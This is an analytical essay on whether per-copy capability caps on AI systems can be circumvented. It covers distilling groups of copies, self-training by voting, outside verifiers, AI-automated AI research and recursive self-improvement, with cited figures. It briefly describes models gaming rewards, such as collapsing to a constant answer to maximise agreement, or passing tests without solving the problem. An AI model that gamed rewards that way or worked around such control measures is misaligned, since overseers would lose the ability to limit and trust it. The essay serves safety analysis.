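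Even a weaker group can supply useful training data. In the same results, a single copy answered 389 questions correctly and the group answered 337, but the group's correct answers included 72 to questions that the single copy had missed. A developer who could recognise correct answers would therefore have them for 461 questions to train on. The single copy might also have answered some of those 72 correctly if it had tried again.

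### Why a gain from extra computation can still be distilled

Tran and Kiela compare systems whose weights stay fixed. Distillation changes the weights, so the computation used to produce a training example is separate from the computation the student later uses to answer a question. For example, the group may use 10,000 tokens on a problem during training, while the student gets 500 for each similar problem afterwards. A test of whether distillation has weakened the cap should compare the student with an original copy when both have 500 tokens.

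Suppose a copy can use five methods for a certain kind of problem, only one of which works on any given problem, and it picks one at random. Each attempt takes 500 tokens. A single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, while 20 attempts use 10,000 tokens and include at least one success about 99% of the time. A developer collects the successful attempts from many such problems and trains the model on them. If the model learns to recognise which method suits which problem, it can solve most new problems of this kind in 500 tokens, without repeating the group's failed attempts.

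In this example, it makes no difference whether 20 copies make one attempt each or one copy makes 20 attempts in a row. If Tran and Kiela are right that groups often do better because they use more computation, a developer can often distill one copy's long sessions instead, as Gwern suggested OpenAI was doing with o1. This would weaken the cap in the same way as distilling a group.

The shorter answers in Zuo and colleagues' experiments are direct evidence that this can happen. When the 1.5B model began training on the easiest problems, 64 attempts at one question took about 150,000 tokens. After training, the model used 624 tokens per answer, about a quarter of what one original copy had used, and was right far more often. It would have exceeded an accuracy cap even if the cap had also fixed the number of tokens. *AgentArk*'s students likewise write one answer, whereas a debate of five copies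 over three rounds produces up to 15.

Distillation can't remove steps that every solution needs. To multiply two 50-digit numbers by the school method, a copy has to compute 2,500 single-digit products. A thousand copies can divide these up and finish quickly, but their record contains no failed attempts to cut, so a student limited to 500 tokens would have to find a much shorter method or fail. Research probably involves both failed attempts and necessary steps. A student could learn from a large group which approaches to a problem are dead ends, and still need as long as anyone else to carry out the approach that works.

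Compute is not much of an obstacle to training models of this size. Luo and colleagues needed about six hours on one H100 graphics processor to train an 8B student by plain imitation, and about 20 hours on eight H100s for process-aware distillation. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the debates.

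## When do the gains stop, and what do outside checks add?

One round of training on the output of copies its own size sometimes raises a model's score a lot. Whether more rounds help depends on how well whoever or whatever grades the answers can tell good ones from bad. When the copies grade their own work, their grades usually stop being useful after a few rounds, and further training can leave the model worse than it started. Running a program or checking a proof supplies information that the copies lack, so training with these outside checks can continue for longer.

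### What a round of self-marking can gain

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains by marking its own answers. A generator *f* writes many answers to each question, and a verifier *g*, which may be the same model, scores them. The developer then gives more weight to answers with high scores, or simply drops all those below a pass mark. If *J*(*f*) is the average true score of the generator's answers, the generation-verification gap is the improvement from marking alone, before any training:

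gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier passes 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 right and 20 wrong ones pass. About 67% of the passing answers are right, compared with 50% of all answers, so the gap is about 17 points. If the verifier passed right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however many answers the model wrote.

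A student then learns to imitate the reweighted answers. If its score ends up within ε of theirs, the improvement from round *t* to the next is at least

*J*(*f*ₜ₊₁) − *J*(*f*ₜ) ≥ gap(*f*ₜ, *g*) − ε

This formula has the same form as the gain and loss in Christiano's scheme, where the gap is the group's gain and ε is the most that imitation can lose. It gives a minimum improvement, and the same assumption also implies a maximum of gap + ε. With an ε of 3 points, the student in the example would improve by between 14 and 20 points. Once the gap is near zero, a round can change the score by little more than the imitation error.

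Song and colleagues had each model answer every question 128 times and mark each answer once. In one method, the verifier compares the probabilities that the model gives to the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model writes a short justification before its verdict. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, some of the results were:

| Model | Answers right before marking | Gap, marking by probability | Gap, marking with a justification |
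|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Small models gained little, and only with some ways of marking. Song and colleagues go further and conclude that small models can't improve themselves, naming the first three models in the table as examples. This is true of the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, but the other two had gaps of 2 to 3 points when they marked by probability.

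The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a finished grid should be easy, most models gained nothing. But Qwen-2 72B improved, from 8.8% of all its answers being right to 25.8% of those kept after marking.

When Song and colleagues used different models as generator and verifier, better verifiers increased the gap and better generators reduced it, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. If capped copies have to mark their successor's work, they therefore become less useful as markers each time the successor improves.

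Having each new model grade its own answers didn't stop the gap from shrinking either. Song and colleagues repeated the process with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K, at a similar speed for all sizes, and in about four rounds on harder competition problems. Part of the first round's improvement in the two smaller models came only from learning the required answer format. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and wrote at most 512 tokens per answer, so models that can check their work at length may keep improving for more rounds.

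The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small *k* and fell for large *k*. The model was right more often on a single attempt, but it no longer solved some problems that it used to solve occasionally. This is probably because the model fails to recognise some rare correct answers, so they don't reach the training data. When Song and colleagues marked the 7B model's answers with the true solutions, pass@k no longer fell at large *k*. It still fell when they used the 72B model, which is a better judge but still makes mistakes.

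### How training brings out what a model already knows

A model can learn from its own answers even though they come entirely from its weights. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that such training creates no new information, but suggest that models have "hidden knowledge" that is hard to get at in a single attempt, and that training makes it easier to use. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model's probability towards the responses the model itself rates highest.

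In the case they study most closely, the rating is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Suppose a model starts 60% of its solutions with "Let x", which continue in six equally likely ways, and the other 40% with "Suppose", which always continue in the same way. At very low temperature, the model picks "Let x", the more likely opening, and produces a solution with a probability of only 10%. The solution that starts with "Suppose" has a probability of 40% and so gets the highest rating, but the model only finds it by sampling several solutions and comparing them.

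Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest rating. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than always picking the most likely next word. They then trained some of the models on the selected responses, and those models improved even without the extra sampling.

The method works only if the original model is likely enough to produce good responses. If the model produces a good proof once in 1,000 attempts, 50 attempts will include one only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues say that, in theory, reinforcement learning can overcome this limit by deliberately exploring unusual responses.

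Sharpening is enough to break a per-copy cap that a developer has set by testing single attempts, because the weights may support much more.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to training that rewards a model for confidence or for agreeing with its own majority vote. They argue that all such rewards reinforce the preferences the model started with. This helps a model that tends to be confident where it is right and harms one that tends to be confident where it is wrong.

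### Wrong majorities and unlucky votes

A majority vote can fail because the copies tend towards a wrong answer, or because too few of them voted and chance decided the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two for questions with only two possible answers:

*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*) × *V*

*U* is the probability that a limited vote is wrong. *B* is 1 if the majority would be wrong even with unlimited votes, and 0 if it would be right. *V* is the probability that the limited vote differs from that unlimited majority. When *B* is 0, the limited vote is wrong only if chance overturns the majority, so *U* equals *V*. When *B* is 1, the limited vote is right only if chance overturns the majority, so *U* equals 1 − *V*.

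Suppose that on 70% of questions each answer is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 30% with probability 0.3. One copy scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65%. Votes of different sizes score as follows:

| Votes per question | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 1.7% | 70.5% |
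| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Nine votes give a slightly higher score than 25 votes, because a small vote still sometimes gets a harder question right by luck. With more votes, the score approaches 70%. A student trained on those votes would stay at 70% in later rounds, because its copies share its errors. It would therefore exceed a cap of 68% but not one of 75%.

Wang and colleagues also give a limit on how much chance can matter. If each answer is right with probability ρ and there are *m* votes, then

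*V* ≤ exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²)

With ρ = 0.8 and 32 votes, this is about 0.3%. With ρ = 0.55, it takes about 600 votes to guarantee that it is below 5%. Copies that are nearly evenly split therefore need many more votes, but a developer can solve that problem by running more attempts. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, going from 16 to 64 attempts per question made both the labels and the training steadier.

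If most attempts produce the wrong answer, making more of them won't correct the majority vote. Nobody can reliably detect the error without an outside check, because the copies may agree just as strongly on a wrong answer as on a right one. With more than two possible answers, the formula no longer holds exactly, but extra votes still only make the most common answer more likely to win.

### What happens when self-training goes on for too long

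Zuo and colleagues' large gains came from training on a test's own questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used much the same method but tested the model on competitions it hadn't trained on. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of mathematics problems, using the majority answer from 32 attempts at each problem as the label. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training, whichever set it trained on, and with two of the sets it matched a model trained on the true answers. This is better evidence that self-training teaches something general.

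The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. With this set, the model's score peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at roughly three-quarters of the score eventually reached by training on the true answers. Then it collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward, because copies that always give the same answer always agree. With one of the easier sets, the model also collapsed if training went through the problems more than twice.

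He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every method they tried that relied on the model's own signals. Adjusting the training settings didn't prevent the fall, and its timing depended mainly on the starting model. They propose using the number of training steps before the fall to quickly estimate how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

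- They stopped training early, using true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) to find the peak. Scores on the other tests peaked at almost the same step.
- They took all the labels from votes by the original model. Training stayed stable and the results were about as good.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers to the whole set. The share of copies that agreed on an answer was enough to pick out the easy problems, so this required no true answers.

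Fixed labels from the original copies' votes seem to have been enough for most of the gain, and updating the labels mainly made training less stable. This is surprising, because one would expect labels to get better as the model improves.

Training on small sets of questions may also be safer. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which every attempt received the same reward, so there was nothing left to learn. He et al. also found that small sets prevented collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer was wrong on every question.

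Wang and colleagues' results make this look less dependable. They trained five small models on six tests and reported scores at the end of training, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop. Plain majority voting collapsed in 3 of the 30 runs, and a method that rewards confidence collapsed in 11. In one of the failures, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Its attempts agreed more and more, its labels were nearly all wrong, and its score fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was much larger on 1,351 university-level mathematics questions, where the same model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with plain majority voting.

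Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller changes to the model when the vote is close. It also saves a model's solutions to a question once all its attempts agree, and trains on them again if a later vote gives a different answer. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose to 45.3% on the 1,351 questions. For another model and test, training on the saved solutions raised the final score from 56.3% to 58.4%. But the method preserves strong agreement even when the copies all agree on a wrong answer. It still collapsed on AIME 2025 for two of the five models.

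Collapse limits how far self-training can go, but it does little to make a cap on each copy more effective. A developer can save the model at regular intervals and use the version from before its performance fell. A few hundred correct answers are enough to identify that version.

### What tests, proof checkers and experiments add

An outside check judges an answer by something other than the copies' opinions. In the example with two kinds of question, voting gives the right answer at most 72% of the time. But if the copies make ten attempts at each question, at least one is right about 99% of the time, because even on the harder questions all ten fail only 3% of the time. A perfect checker would identify the right answers, and the developer could then train on them, including those that a vote would have discarded.

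An outside checker doesn't have to share the copies' limits. A proof checker can check a proof that no copy could judge reliably, because it only tests whether each step follows from the rules. A per-copy cap doesn't restrict such a program, so capped copies can use it to produce better training data than their own judgement would allow.

On hard problems the checker has to be very accurate. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones pass, so only 9% of the training data is right. To make 99% of it right, the checker could pass only about one in every 100,000 wrong answers.

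Outside checks have different weaknesses. A program's test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include, so a model trained against it may learn to pass those cases without solving the problem. A proof checker confirms that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Experiments can settle questions that nobody could answer from existing knowledge, which makes them the most valuable check for research. But they can take months and give noisy results, so a developer may get only dozens of training examples from them in the time it takes tests on a computer to produce millions.

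*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* combines an outside check with voting. A language model turns the calculations in each attempt into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the result with the attempt's answer. An attempt that passes counts as several votes. Across five models, this raised the average score on three mathematics tests by 1.5 to 2.9 points over plain voting. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B improved most on the hardest test, AIME 2024, scoring 20.8% compared with 15.8% under plain voting. On the easiest level of another test, it improved only from 95.0% to 95.2%, because the majority is rarely wrong there.

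These gains may be modest because the program is based on the attempt it checks, so the check is only partly independent of the copies. The program can catch a multiplication error, but if the attempt misread the question, the program will probably contain the same misreading.

He and colleagues tested rewards based on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The model kept improving without the collapse they had seen with rewards based on votes and confidence. They call this evidence preliminary, and such tasks are the most favourable case.

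### Can this training teach a model to solve new problems?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with outside checks gives a model new abilities or only makes its rare successes more frequent. A good reason to doubt that it gives new abilities is that a model earns no reward on a problem it never solves, so it learns nothing directly from that problem. Any new ability has to come from what the model learns on other problems.

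In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had very many attempts. The researchers concluded that training had mainly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

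Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that such training had been too short and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. They reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

Pass@k can't easily settle this, partly because many attempts give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. An original model whose answers vary a lot may therefore get credit for problems it can't really solve. Guessing matters much less for programs and proofs, where a random attempt almost never passes. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that fails 1,000 times might still have succeeded on attempt 5,000.

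In Song and colleagues' experiment with true solutions, pass@k at large *k* stayed high, which suggests that this kind of training doesn't have to narrow a model's range. But the experiment tested only one model on grade-school problems and trained it for only a few rounds.

Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. He and colleagues argue that a model can't discover new knowledge by rewarding its own preferences, but leave open how far outside checks can take it. Wang and colleagues found that their trained models solved some problems that the original model's vote had got wrong. They suggest that learning from one problem helped the models with related ones. However, the original model could have solved those problems in a minority of its attempts, so the ability may not have been new. After training, one model also failed to solve about a tenth of the problems that its vote had solved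 before.

This training causes problems for a per-copy cap even if the more pessimistic view of it is right. For example, a model might solve each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts before training. Afterward, it might solve each of 80 of them in 90% of its attempts and never solve the other 20.

| | One attempt per problem | 100 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 99% |
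| After training | 72% | 80% |

The trained model can't solve any new problems and can no longer solve a fifth of those it could solve before, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But if a copy's budget allows one attempt, its success rate has risen from 5% to 72%, which would be well above a cap of 50%.

If training only makes rare successes frequent, further rounds can't raise the score above the share of problems that the original model could solve with many attempts. In this example, that limit is nearly all of the problems. The limit is more useful for problems that the original model would practically never solve, such as making a major discovery.

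Even there it may not hold for long projects, because they consist of smaller steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a copy gets each one right 60% of the time. The whole project succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts would most likely record no successes. If training with a check on every step raises the success rate per step to 95%, the project succeeds 36% of the time. The model already knew how to do each step, and training only made it more reliable. A test of the whole project would still show a new ability, and anyone who had set a cap based on the earlier test would find that one copy could now finish work that had seemed out of its reach.

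## Could capped AI researchers design a stronger model rather than teach it by example?

Capped copies could also work as AI researchers, and then the successor wouldn't need to learn from their answers. They would instead improve how it is trained by providing a more efficient algorithm, cleaner data, new training tasks, or experimental results that show which of these help. AlphaGo Zero's designers, for example, wrote the search and the training procedure but supplied no games of their own, and the program became far better at Go than they were. If the designers had all shared a mistaken belief about some opening, the program would not have learned it, whereas a model trained on their games probably would have.

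### What the copies would hand over

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. With better algorithms, a developer using the same amount of computing power gets a more capable model.

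Progress of this kind can come from many small steps, each within human ability. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% per step. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, according to The Decoder. At that rate, the whole gain took about 5,600 hours, less than three years of one person's working time. Capping each copy at human level would not have ruled out any of these steps. However, METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by the summer of 2026.

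The copies could also write training environments, which are sets of tasks with a program that scores each attempt. Checking a finished sudoku takes a few lines of code, so a copy that can't solve the hardest puzzles can still write an environment in which a successor learns to solve them by trial and error. It could also write one for making programs run faster, scored by running time. It couldn't easily write one for research plans, because no short program can score them. Training in these environments therefore depends on outside checks as much as training on the copies' answers does.

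Work on training data falls between designing a stronger model and teaching it by example. A successor trained on texts the copies wrote is still imitating them, but if the copies only filter existing texts or find better ones, it can learn things that none of them knew. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, so this kind of work may matter more than it seems.

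### If copies can do any job, they can staff a laboratory

The argument that a cap can't block this route is that people have designed systems that beat them at particular tasks, and a capped copy that can replace a human in any job can replace those designers. A laboratory staffed by such copies can therefore design systems that beat the copies, as Conjecture's own test for its human-range systems implies.

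Replacing a laboratory's human staff with the same number of capped copies leaves its pace unchanged, and the staff would have built the stronger model anyway. The argument therefore doesn't yet show that the copies make anything worse. But they could speed up the work, because a developer can run far more of them than the number of people it could hire. The danger from this route depends mainly on how much extra researchers speed up research.

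Being able to do "any job" is also a demanding condition. Most people couldn't have designed AlphaGo Zero, and copies with the ability of an average office worker may not be able to either. A developer could set the cap below the level of a good AI researcher, but the copies would then be much less useful for the problems Conjecture wants solved, including alignment, which takes many of the same skills.

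The inference from particular tasks to general ability is weaker still. Building a superhuman Go player doesn't show that anyone can build a superhuman researcher. Current models are also uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent documentation from AI companies shows models generally beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solving few complex debugging problems. Still, a successor breaks the cap if it exceeds it on even one task that the cap was supposed to keep out of reach.

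### What a laboratory needs besides researchers

Laboratories also need processors, and adding researchers doesn't add processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing power for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest for experiments. A million copies with ideas to test would have to share the same processors, some of which would be in use running the copies.

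Suppose a project takes four days of thinking and programming and one day of waiting for a training run. If copies did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would finish five times faster, and adding more copies wouldn't speed it up further. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the total gain. Anthropic met this limit when its AI model, Claude, began writing more of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has begun to automate review, but automation can't remove the need for the training run.

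Copies could get round the shortage by experimenting on small models, but the results may often not carry over to large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates give a 98-fold gain at the largest scale and an 8-fold gain at small scale. A team confined to small experiments might therefore miss most of the improvements that matter at full size. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they had large computers and were looking for ways to use them.

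Copies may also lack research judgement, the ability to tell which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic saw this as the main gap keeping humans involved. The gap may be closing. In a test of its own product, Anthropic compared decisions its researchers had made with Claude's choices in the same situations. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. An outside study of four attempts at autonomous research, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found weaknesses in carrying out ideas as well as in choosing them.

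Copies can partly make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, as search does for a weak first guess in Go. In AI research, this works for changes that take minutes to test, such as faster code, but not for changes that need a large training run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the lowest apples, then gets no further until somebody builds a taller one. Adding more robots of the same height would only get the low apples picked sooner.

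### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

If the successor, or a growing number of capped copies, then does the next round of research, progress might speed up with each round. That depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists describe this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Doubling all the work ever done on AI software would make the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

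Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of processors stays fixed. Each doubling in efficiency lets the developer run twice as many copies, so research effort accumulates twice as fast. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four go like this:

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
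|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 34 months |
| 1.4 | 12 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 42 months |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 | 119 months |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (about 67 months when *r* is 1.4). Real software would reach some limit first. When *r* is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. Even in the bottom row, software is 32 times as efficient after ten years, which may be more than enough to train a model above the cap.

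This loop can run while every copy stays under its cap, because adding copies increases the total research effort. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles the effort, which is usually an overestimate because research is seldom so easy to divide.

The most widely used estimates of *r* come from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adjusted this figure, partly because better software makes each copy more capable as well as reducing the computing power it needs. Both organisations think *r* could be above 1 but regard the evidence as mixed. Forethought then simulated the loop with fixed computing power, adding an initial jump in speed when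 AI takes over the research and a ceiling on software progress 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

The estimate from computer vision may be too high for this purpose. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to the added researchers came from running more experiments. The estimate also comes from a field growing from a small size, so it is weak evidence of how much the millionth researcher would add.

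For language models, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1, the border between steady growth and an explosion. But they also list an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, that would make *r* about 2.1 (ln 10 divided by ln 3), so uncertainty about efficiency growth alone is enough to change the forecast.

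Scarce computing power raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies divide their spending sensibly, this share also indicates how strongly research responds to extra labour. Doubling the workforce with processors fixed would then multiply research effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The loop would speed up only if *r* were above 3, and at an *r* of 1.4 each doubling would take about 30% longer than the last. If labour can't replace experiments at all, extra copies soon add nothing.

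The threshold could also fall back towards 1, because better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling in efficiency halves that requirement, the same processors can run twice as many experiments, and the shortage no longer slows the loop. Researchers have tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the results inconclusive.

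Without more computing power, better algorithms may eventually stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computing power *T* multiplied by either *T* or algorithmic efficiency *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also rises. If capability works this way, capped copies could design a much stronger model before anyone has the computing power to train it.

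### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming a formula for how copies and processors combine. They ask instead how much extra research a company gets from a slightly better model. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

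They set the first term, *r*, at 1. They estimate the third at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index has to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate that the real figure has been at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

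Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high, which would put the true average below 9%. But they also believe the return is rising, and the return on the latest few of the 16 points may be much larger than the average. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such progress could also be narrow. AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can score, including many ways of optimising algorithms. But if code already uses a processor at 50% of its capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as efficient. And if two necessary processes each use half the computing power, perfecting one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of progress that stall when the easy part is finished. Capped researchers might therefore produce a successor that is far above the cap in programming and mathematics but hardly better than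 they are at running a business.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published some of the most detailed figures on AI's role in AI research. It rates its research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without any human. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform, so the collective is already large.

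All of these figures are self-reported, and Claude did much of the rating. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude overestimates its own part, the 26% is too high. The index also doesn't measure speed, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up the work much if the other tasks are the bottleneck.

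Another internal study by Anthropic suggests that people often do slow the work down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Without those waits, the same agents could work up to five times as many hours. But some of the waits are for decisions that require judgement, and that judgement would be lost without the person.

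OpenAI's figures mostly measure how heavily its researchers use AI. A chart from its September 2026 report, reproduced by Willison, shows daily spending on coding agents per researcher rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much research this use of AI produced.

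The best evidence on speed comes from outside the companies, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own estimates had been a little lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the later documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7.

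METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. This doesn't establish that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic still relied on human researchers and growing computing power throughout.

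The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The benchmarks are largely tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

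Employees gave much higher figures. Those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the two models are less than five points apart on the capabilities index, that doubling would exceed the 15% per point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. But METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Employees answered them with little thought, and a person who finishes one part of a project 12 times faster doesn't speed up the whole company 12-fold.

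METR also looked for anything that would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR has no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Humans still directed most of this work. METR's interviewees described AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. If METR's estimate is roughly right, models with that limitation still brought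 the next generation much sooner. A cap that only stopped each copy from doing the most important AI research unaided would have allowed nearly all of this acceleration.

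## Does the successor inherit the good behaviour of the copies that trained it?

A cap keeps each copy in a capability range where people know from long experience what safe behaviour looks like and how to enforce it. A successor above the cap is outside that range, so its developer needs another reason to trust it. One possible reason is that a model trained on the output of well-behaved copies may behave well too. Christiano's scheme depends on this.

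### An overseer that is always stronger than its student

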